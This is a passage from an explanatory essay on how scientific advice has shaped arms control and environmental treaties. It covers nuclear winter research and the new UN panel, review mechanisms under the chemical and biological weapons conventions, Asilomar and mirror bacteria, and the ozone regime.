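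Sagan published his policy argument that winter in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, he proposed that a climatic disaster became likely at around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and that governments should cut their arsenals below that level. The two superpowers then had nearly 20,000 long-range warheads between them.

The physics did not yield a threshold number of warheads that negotiators could write into a treaty, because the danger depends on targets as much as on warheads. A thousand warheads exploded over oil refineries and city centres would make far more smoke than a thousand aimed at missile silos in empty country. A government that believed in a threshold might also plan a first strike just below it, or build smaller and more accurate weapons that start fewer fires. Sagan was open about wanting disarmament, so he was not the stealth advocate that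 Pielke warns against. The problem was that he presented a rough guess about policy alongside better-supported calculations.

### "Nuclear autumn" and the official reviews

The US National Research Council reviewed nuclear winter in *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). For a war of 6,500 megatons, it assumed 180 million tonnes of smoke in its main case but considered 20 to 650 million tonnes plausible. It concluded that severe effects were a clear possibility, but that nobody could yet say how likely they were.

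Three-dimensional climate models then predicted less cooling. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that oceans warmed the land and rain removed much of the smoke. In their model, a summer war cooled the land at northern middle latitudes by roughly 12°C on average, about a third of the drop in the TTAPS main scenario. They compared the result to autumn rather than winter, and newspapers treated "nuclear autumn" as a refutation of the original forecast. Thompson and Schneider also rejected Sagan's threshold and thought human extinction extremely unlikely.

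They still thought the danger was real, and an international study explains why. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body set up by the world's scientific academies and unions, had brought together about 300 scientists from some 30 countries. Its *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* (1985–86) found that farming could fail long before the ground froze. A drop of a few degrees in the growing season can keep rice or wheat from ripening, so a 12°C drop in July would be more than enough to do so. Most countries hold food for only a few months, and SCOPE concluded that more people might starve in countries outside the war than would die from the explosions.

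The forecast's clearest effect on diplomacy was to give countries that had no nuclear weapons, and expected to take no part in a nuclear war, a scientific reason to demand a say in preventing one. In January 1985 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania cited nuclear winter in a joint appeal for disarmament, and that December the UN General Assembly asked for a study. The study, published in 1988, confirmed that the climatic effects of a nuclear war put every country in extreme danger, including those far from the explosions, as Diaz-Maurin (2024) recounts in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*.

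### Did it move Reagan and Gorbachev?

Remarks by Reagan and Gorbachev suggest that the forecast of nuclear winter influenced arms control. In a February 1985 interview with the New York Times, Reagan recalled that a volcano had once left many countries without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange might do. Gorbachev went further in a 2000 interview, saying that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

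The Reagan administration's actions at the time give less support to the idea that the forecast changed policy. Reagan had said in April 1982, before anyone had used the term nuclear winter, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, seven months before Sagan's campaign. When Congress asked the Pentagon what nuclear winter meant for policy, the Pentagon accepted in its March 1985 report that the effect was possible, but argued that this strengthened the case for existing policy, including missile defence.

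Gorbachev was better placed to be persuaded. Evgeny Velikhov, who also advised him on missile defence, took part in the public exchanges on nuclear winter, and two Soviet modellers, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, had reported severe cooling in 1983. Their work was not fully independent of Western research, because they had adapted an American climate model and taken the quantity of smoke from Western studies. However, Gorbachev described his motives fifteen years later, after he had become an environmental campaigner, and he had other reasons to disarm, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

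The treaties are probably the best evidence of the forecast's effect, and it does not seem to have shaped them. Superinteressante repeats a common claim that nuclear winter studies contributed to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but that treaty removed only a few per cent of the world's warheads and left the superpowers many times above Sagan's threshold. The 1991 treaty on long-range weapons allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Negotiators argued over missile ranges, launchers and the future of missile defence, and none of the limits they agreed on came from a calculation about smoke. The forecast may have strengthened a horror of nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev already felt.

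### The argument about soot

Interest in nuclear winter faded after the Cold War, and a wrong prediction contributed. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke mostly stayed low and the effects were regional. Scientists could learn little about firestorms from this, because firestorms are much more intense than separate oil fires, but it showed how much the effects of smoke depend on the height it reaches.

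In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues re-examined nuclear winter with modern climate models. In *Climatic Consequences of Regional Nuclear Conflicts* they assumed that India and Pakistan exploded a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities, putting five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by about 1.25°C and had not fully recovered ten years later. A companion paper, *Nuclear Winter Revisited*, found that 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia would cool the world by 7 to 8°C. The soot in these simulations rose higher than the models of the 1980s had allowed, so the cooling lasted years instead of months.

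In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used crop and fishery models to estimate how soot from six hypothetical nuclear wars would reduce the food supply, and how many people the remaining food could not support. They estimated more than two billion deaths for the larger wars between India and Pakistan and more than five billion for a war between the United States and Russia.

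The table lists these results beside a rough calculation of the light lost, which assumes that the soot spreads evenly over the earth and that each gram blocks about five square metres of sunlight. The share of overhead sunlight blocked is then 1 − e^(−5m), where m is the number of grams of soot above each square metre of ground.

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | Overhead sunlight blocked | Global cooling (Robock and colleagues) | People without food after two years (Xia and colleagues) |
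|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 5% | about 1.25°C | 255 million |
| about 50 million tonnes | 39% | 3 to 4°C | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 77% | 7 to 8°C | 5.3 billion |

The famine figures assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. The first assumption seems realistic after a nuclear war, but the second is probably too pessimistic over several years. But the study also left out radioactive fallout, damaged ports and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the famine worse.

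The most serious challenge came from Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled the same war between India and Pakistan. When they placed five million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their climate model produced about as much cooling as Robock's. But they also simulated the fires, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot. Nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it, so the climate barely changed.

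The two groups agree fairly well about what high-altitude soot would do but disagree about how much would get there. Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated a thinly built American suburb for only 40 minutes and had left out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume. Reisner's group answered that extra fuel made little difference, because dense fuel runs short of oxygen. Neither group can run the experiment that would settle the dispute, and each has critics who distrust its motives, because Reisner's group works for a weapons laboratory and some of Robock's campaign for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

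The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress had ordered five years earlier, left the dispute unresolved. It examined each step from targets to food supplies and found large gaps in knowledge, especially about what would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It recommended collecting better data and comparing models systematically. Toon still thinks the deaths could approach the population of the planet, but even he accepts some of this uncertainty. The abstract of his October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), calls deaths from blast and burns relatively easy to compute and those from environmental changes "difficult to predict".

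### A new UN study, and who voted against it

In December 2023 the scientific advisers to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, recommended a new UN study. Reaching Critical Will, the campaign group that published *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024), helped to win support for it. Ireland and New Zealand took the proposal to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* notes that the committee decides by majority, not consensus, so the nuclear-armed states could oppose the proposal but not block it.

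| | First Committee, 1 November 2024 | General Assembly, 24 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | For | For |
| France, Russia, United Kingdom | Against | Against |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Abstained | Did not vote |
| All members | 144 for, 3 against, 30 abstentions | 136 for, 3 against, 29 abstentions |

France and Britain reportedly urged their NATO allies to vote against the UN General Assembly resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), without success. The Assembly's voting record shows that Germany, Italy, Canada and Norway voted in favour, while Poland, Spain, Sweden and others abstained.

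Britain gave the fullest public reasons. In *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, its disarmament ambassador, David Riley, told the committee that governments had long known the facts and that a panel could not produce new evidence or bring disarmament closer. He also called the panel's objectives ill-defined and hoped that voluntary contributions would cover its cost. Riley was right that nobody needs a panel to learn that nuclear war would be terrible, but whether a regional war would starve millions of people or billions is still an open question. Diaz-Maurin cites a 2023 report by the US National Academies which found that the Pentagon's models concentrate on immediate effects and military objectives, and so account for only part of the consequences.

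The United States worried instead that the study would "be used to promote political goals" (quoted in Acheson 2024, *From the Ashes of the First Committee*). Some supporters did have such goals. Robock, for example, told Diaz-Maurin that the report would speed up adoption of the ban treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* does not list Russia among the states that explained their votes.

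Another possible motive appears in testimony to the US National Academies in 2023. Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by the US military's nuclear command, warned that deterrence would weaken if Russia and China thought fear of environmental damage would stop the United States from using its weapons. This argument gives a nuclear-armed government a reason to dislike the research even if the findings are correct. China had less to lose from voting in favour. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, told Diaz-Maurin that the vote let China present itself as the more responsible power and might ease pressure on it to explain its growing arsenal.

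### The panel's members and work

The UN General Assembly resolution *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) asks the panel to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war in the days, weeks and decades afterwards, from local to planetary scale. The panel may commission new studies, including models, and must identify where further research is needed. Its 21 members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The resolution offers UN meeting facilities for up to ten days of consultations in each of 2025 and 2026, and encourages governments to contribute money or help in kind. This is very little support for a group that might need to pay for large fire simulations.

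Secretary-General António Guterres named the panel's members in July 2025. They include Stenchikov, the Soviet modeller of 1983 and a co-author of Robock's in 2007; Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who was not an author of the dissenting study; and Zhao Wuwen of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. No member comes from a Russian institution. If the panel can agree, the presence of members from two weapons laboratories should make its findings harder for the US and Chinese governments to dismiss.

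At its first meeting, in September 2025, the panel chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair and Andrew Haines, a professor of public health in London, as vice-chair, although Britain had voted against creating the panel. Cetto told the First Committee that three working groups had begun to compile studies and discuss scenarios (*Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, 2025). One covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, another the direct effects on people, farming and ecosystems, and the third the resulting damage to economies, governments and infrastructure.

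According to Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025), the panel also made Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, a deputy chair. He told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race. His experience gives him strong standing to speak about these weapons, but the panel had barely started its work, and most published models do not predict extinction. Governments that expected the panel's report to be political can now quote his statement to support that view.

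The panel planned its first consultations with outside experts for December 2025. At a consultation about the panel in New York in April 2026, during the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, campaigners asked for regular contact with it, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The UN disarmament office (UNODA) scheduled a session in Geneva for September in its notice *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2026). Outside scientists have been working alongside the panel, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November, collects papers from a workshop in Stockholm.

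The General Assembly will consider the final report in 2027. Ireland's representative described the panel as a one-time effort, according to the UN's *In 79 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 24 Drafts*. No UN body will have the job of revising the panel's conclusions if better models of burning cities appear after that.

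## How do the bans on chemical and biological weapons take in new science?

A treaty that bans a whole class of weapons needs ongoing scientific advice rather than a one-time panel, because chemists and biologists keep making things its negotiators had never heard of.

The texts of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 cover new science in the same way. Both ban every relevant agent, known or unknown, unless its holder has a permitted purpose and keeps only the types and amounts that fit it. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, makes a new poison illegal as a weapon as soon as someone makes it. But somebody still has to notice the poison, work out what it does and check who is making it. The chemical treaty has an inspectorate and a permanent board of scientists to help, and the biological treaty has neither.

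### The Scientific Advisory Board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the chemical treaty. Its inspectors visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, which first met in 1998.

The Board has 25 members, up from 20 at the start. Governments nominate candidates, and the OPCW's director-general chooses among them. Members serve as individuals for up to two three-year terms. The director-general typically sends the Board specific questions and passes its answers on to governments (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2021). The Board can also suggest topics.

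The Board's 25 members cannot cover the whole of chemistry, so it sets up temporary working groups, which bring in outside specialists on one subject for about two years. Earlier groups studied the merging of chemistry with biology and the forensic methods used to investigate attacks. A group on AI began work in 2025. In 2022 an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had reported that when it set its drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, the software generated 40,000 in less than six hours, including some known nerve agents. Someone would still have to make and test such molecules, which is much harder than listing them. AI might also help inspectors, for example by finding odd patterns in the data that companies declare.

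The arrangement has weaknesses. Revill and colleagues cite Katie Smallwood's finding that some Board members kept very close ties with their national delegations, and quote a 2001 complaint that governments used the Board as a "dumping ground" for awkward questions that only looked technical. Still, the official whom the Board advises can put a question to it at any time, without first getting 193 member states to agree on the wording.

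### Novichok before and after Salisbury

Novichok is a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret from the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, exposed it in the Russian press in 1992 and published chemical structures in a book in 2008. The agents were not in the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, three lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The ban covers far more chemicals than the schedules do, so using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, but no government had to declare that it was making small amounts for research.

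The Board considered Mirzayanov's claims, but said in its report for the treaty's 2013 review conference that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed or what their properties were. Its scientists had to rely on published work, while several governments knew much more. German newspapers reported in 2018 that German intelligence had obtained a sample in the 1990s and shared the results with allies. In a leaked 2009 cable, the US State Department told its delegates not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's book and to suggest leaving the subject to experts in national capitals.

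Keeping quiet was defensible, because discussing the structures openly might have taught other people what to make. But the silence meant that the treaty's scientists were assessing a danger without the evidence their governments held.

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. Within weeks of the attack, the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The director-general then asked governments for information about new nerve agents and the Board for advice.

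The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the strictest list. Russia replied with a proposal of its own, part of which it later dropped. In November 2019 the member states adopted both proposals by consensus. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty was signed, and they took effect in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found that the nerve agent closely resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

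An earlier listing would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack, because a government with a secret stock of nerve agents would hardly have declared it. But it might have led more hospitals and laboratories to prepare. The Board could have recommended an earlier listing if it had seen the German results, so secrecy contributed more to this failure of advice than the Board's design did.

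### A cheap weapon that America did not need

Advice on biological weapons had its greatest success before the treaty banning them existed. In the summer of 1963 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist consulting for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. When he asked why the country wanted them, an officer said they were much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that their low cost was an excellent reason for the United States to get rid of them. A country with a large nuclear arsenal gained little from a cheap way of killing millions of people, while poorer enemies might gain a great deal if the Americans showed them how.

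Meselson spent the next few years making this case to officials, and helped organise a petition that about 5,000 scientists signed. In 1969 his former Harvard colleague Henry Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Meselson sent him papers on the subject. On 25 November that year, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed.

The US government reversed its policy soon after receiving Meselson's advice, which is fairly good evidence that the advice persuaded it. But the US also gave up little by doing so. Commanders doubted that germ weapons would be reliable in battle, and protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had given Nixon a reason to make a popular gesture. Meselson's argument worked partly because he appealed to American interests and did not ask Nixon to sacrifice any.

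The same low opinion of the weapons explains why the 1972 treaty has no verification. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The Americans thought inspections would not work, and were willing to do without them because they had already given up biological weapons and could deter an attack with nuclear ones. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto.

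The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its secret programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought this was plausible. He could not settle the question from outside the country. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he led a team to the city and showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

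### Twenty-one ways to check

In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth and examined 21 measures:

- Away from the site: searching publications, laws and trade data, sharing information, collecting declarations and notifications, watching from satellites, aircraft or the ground, and sampling, observing or auditing from outside the fence.
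- On the site: exchange visits, interviews, visual inspection, checking key equipment, auditing records, taking samples, medical examinations, and continuous monitoring by instruments or staff.

For each measure, the experts asked how well it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets. They found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations might give more information than the same measures used separately. They agreed that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in raising confidence that states were complying with the treaty.

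Governments that wanted a protocol could quote VEREX's finding that the measures were useful, while sceptics could quote its finding that no measure was enough. VEREX's work was sounder than the UN committee's 1946 finding that nuclear control was technically feasible, because it compared actual methods. But like the committee, VEREX did not settle how much confidence a government should demand. In 1994 a special conference set up a new group, again under Tóth, to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

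### Why the United States rejected the protocol

By spring 2001 Tóth had produced a compromise text of about 210 pages. Under it, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would visit some of them at random, and members could request an investigation of a suspected violation. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would make it acceptable.

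His main technical reason was that the protocol would not catch states that cheated. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity in days, and staff can clean up before visitors arrive. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature, so finding one proves little. The draft would also have covered only some of the sites where a state could hide weapons work.

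When violations are rare, inspections can raise many more false suspicions than true ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a thousand declared sites hides weapons work, that inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing it on a visit, and that they wrongly suspect 2% of the innocent sites they visit. After visiting a thousand sites, they would have about 20 false suspicions and an even chance of having found the one real violation.

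Mahley also objected that visits would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets. The drug industry had lobbied hard about the risk to its secrets. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that makes a drug efficiently, and a visitor could carry some of it away in a trace of dust. American officials also worried that other states would use the protocol to attack export controls.

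Supporters had answers to most of these objections. Random visits need not include sampling, and host countries had practised them without giving away secrets. Chemical companies had accepted inspections under the chemical treaty since 1997. On detection, supporters said that visits were meant to make cheating harder and more likely to fail, since a cheat would have to keep false records and a convincing cover story at every declared site. UN inspectors in Iraq had never caught anyone making weapons, but by 1995 they had shown that the country had imported far more growth medium for microbes than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted to a weapons programme. Critics of the US position added that the United States had argued for weaker visits during the talks and was now complaining that they were weak.

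The answers on trade secrets seem stronger to me, because they draw on the chemical industry's actual experience, while the drug industry's fears were largely hypothetical.

The arguments about detection were more evenly matched. Iraq had lost a war and could not turn inspectors away, whereas teams visiting under the protocol would have had far less power. But the Americans offered nothing better at the time, and in December 2001 they proposed ending the group's mandate. The members have not negotiated a verification protocol since.

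### Three designs for a science body

Without a director-general or an inspectorate, the biological treaty has relied on meetings of national delegations to follow new science. Academies of science complained that these meetings fixed their topics five years ahead and drew in too many non-specialists. In a survey by Revill and colleagues, 39 of the 42 governments that replied wanted something more systematic. They disagreed about who should belong to it:

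| Design | Who takes part | Main difficulty | Backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Experts from any member state | Governments may send diplomats, and the talk drifts into politics | United States and United Kingdom; Finland, Norway and Sweden (2016) |
| Limited | About 20 to 25 chosen experts | Too few people to cover the science, and someone has to choose them | Russia (2016); Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden (2019) |
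| Hybrid | An open group and a small committee | More complicated, with more rules to negotiate | Most of those who stated a preference in August 2023 |

In the survey, 23 governments preferred limited membership and 12 preferred some kind of open body. Sweden had endorsed both ideas within three years, so these positions were not very firm.

In December 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference decided to work towards a mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology. A draft from the day before the conference ended would have created one immediately, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, but the final text only asked a working group to recommend how to set one up. By August 2023, a considerable majority of speakers who expressed a preference favoured the hybrid, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Discussions on the possible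 S&T developments review mechanism* (2023).

The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a group of the world's science academies, had meanwhile decided to try out the hybrid. An open online meeting in November 2023 narrowed the questions, and 38 people from 32 countries then discussed them for three days in Trieste. The Partnership had planned a single meeting but found that it needed both stages to test the design properly.

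The draft now before governments follows the same pattern. A Review Group would be open to experts from every member state, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 would do the more detailed work, with temporary working groups for specific subjects. The experts would serve as individuals. By August 2026, negotiators had agreed that the Review Group should report every year, with a five-year compilation for each review conference.

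### How one objection can stop it

Members of the biological treaty decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After the 2016 review conference failed to agree on a work programme, delegates from all three regional groups blamed a single delegation, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Members of the chemical treaty also seek consensus, but they can vote when they fail to reach it. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

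In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the biological talks from Geneva, names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions. The United States was also an obstacle in August 2026, when it alone refused to accept wording on the geographical balance of the experts.

Some delegations want the scientists themselves to report by consensus, though many of these would accept a report that set out differing views. Delegations also disagree about who could create a temporary working group between the five-yearly review conferences. One proposal would let the mechanism's chair suggest a group, which would go ahead unless a state objected. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) notes a more practical difficulty, that few of the diplomats now negotiating took part in the efforts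 before 2022 to explain how scientific advice works.

The biggest obstacle to the scientific committee, which nearly everyone wants, may be a disagreement about trade. Many developing countries also want a second mechanism, to promote the sharing of biological technology for peaceful use, and the history of the talks makes it hard to imagine governments adopting one without the other. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would give this second mechanism a voluntary fund and a steering group of 20 states, which would itself work by consensus. The committee could therefore fail because of an old dispute in which importing countries want to challenge refusals of export licences and exporting countries want to keep their freedom to refuse.

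At the start of December 2026 the mechanism still did not exist. Delegates had informally or formally agreed on 93.5% of the draft's text by late August, but that agreement lapses if they cannot accept the whole text. Five negotiating days remained, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), and UNODA scheduled them for 7 to 11 December in Geneva. Even a complete text would go to the 2027 review conference, which also decides by consensus. Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons, according to CBW Events. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of these weapons and could cover scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks.

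### What Asilomar left out

Biologists have sometimes responded faster by restricting their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California, to decide how to resume the experiments.

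They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that a few experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines had force because the institutes paid for much of the research and could withdraw grants. Officials relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

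The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This helps to explain how the participants agreed in three and a half days. The treaty banning biological weapons came into force one month later. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly preparing to use the new genetics in weapons, and no laboratory safety rule would have restrained that work.

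### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in an article in *Science* and a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should try to build such an organism unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support the attempt. These requests went further than those of the Asilomar organisers. The scientists did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

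No one can test the danger directly, because the organism does not exist. The scientists who warned of it reasoned from how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria and how predators and viruses keep those bacteria in check. They wanted to act early because a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

The response has been quick by diplomatic standards, but it consists of advice that does not bind governments. Scientists discussed the warning at an Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. The US National Academies published their own review in 2026.

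The main disagreement is about where research towards a mirror organism should stop, and it can divide even scientists who agree that nobody should make one. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism is still far off and that broad limits would block useful research. The hardest case is a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It could produce new drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to building a mirror cell.

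The biological treaty would help only in part. Its general purpose criterion already forbids mirror bacteria as weapons, but it would not stop a laboratory from building them out of curiosity, which is a peaceful purpose. For now, the barriers are funders' decisions and colleagues' opinions. These may be enough while only a few laboratories have the skills, but they will become less reliable as the work gets easier. A scientific body attached to the treaty would be an obvious choice to monitor how close anyone has come to building mirror bacteria.

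## What do the ozone and climate panels show about turning science into agreement?

People who design scientific bodies for dangerous technologies, including a climate-style panel on AI, usually start from the ozone and climate panels. Scientists on both have reported to nearly every government for more than thirty years. Ozone is the clearest success. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The climate panel has the most elaborate procedure for getting governments to agree on facts, but its member governments have found it much harder to agree on what to do about them.

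Scientists could publish nearly everything they knew about ozone and climate, which made these subjects easier than weapons in one way. They could do this because a government that cheated on ozone, for example, gained cheap refrigerators but no military advantage.

### A treaty before the proof

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, which shields the ground from most of that light:

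- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + O → Cl + O2

The chlorine atom comes out of these reactions unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* recounts that within about a year the spray-can maker Johnson Wax gave up CFCs and Oregon banned them in aerosols, and that the United States had banned them in aerosols nationally by October 1978. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the forecasts kept changing. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and only 2 to 4% in 1984.

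In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this hole. The American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine reacted much faster on the icy clouds of the polar winter, while other scientists blamed winds or the solar cycle.

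Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while that argument was still going on. They agreed to freeze the use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. That same month, researchers using aircraft flown from Chile into the hole found that ozone dropped sharply wherever a reactive form of chlorine rose. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel under NASA's Robert Watson attributed the hole to CFCs and reported smaller losses over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

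Scientists had agreed since the 1970s that CFCs would destroy some ozone, and in 1986 about 150 of them published a joint international assessment in place of the usual competing national ones. But when governments signed, the most alarming evidence still had no confirmed explanation, and the negotiators had formally left it out of their calculations.

### How the parties tightened the limits

The 50% cut was a political compromise. The United States had proposed cuts of up to 95%, and the European Community had wanted little more than a freeze.

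Rough arithmetic shows why halving emissions was not enough. A gas that lasts about a century in the atmosphere loses roughly 1% of its stock each year. Suppose factories add 6% a year, so that the stock grows by 5%. If emissions are halved, the stock still grows by 2%. Emissions have to fall by five-sixths, or 83%, before it stops growing. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had done this calculation with real data before Montreal and arrived at about 85%.

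The treaty made it fairly easy to correct the figure later. Its parties must review the limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. If they cannot reach consensus on a tighter limit for a chemical the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can impose one, and it binds every party without further ratification. The parties have never needed to hold such a vote, but any government thinking of holding out knows it could lose one. Only new chemicals require a full amendment.

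The panels on the atmosphere and on environmental effects assess how bad the damage is, and a separate panel on technology and economics examines which chemicals industry can do without. Its committees cover particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents, and many of their members are engineers from companies that make or buy the chemicals. In 1989 the technical experts reported that industry could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, which atmospheric scientists could not have worked out alone. The next year in London, governments agreed to end CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996.

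Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives these committees much of the credit in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). Companies sent good engineers partly to learn what rivals had discovered. Electronics firms, for example, had thought a CFC solvent essential for cleaning circuit boards, until engineers found other cleaners and a soldering method that made cleaning unnecessary. An engineer who exaggerated a difficulty also risked being contradicted by another member who had solved it. The method worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide for which some farmers kept requesting exemptions long after others had stopped using it.

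### Scientists, officials or DuPont?

Haas regards ozone as one of his best cases. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, another essay in his 1992 special issue, argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers influenced the timing and strictness of the rules. Its members persuaded individuals, and some controlled the channels through which governments made decisions. They won over the United States and DuPont, which changed the choices open to everyone else.

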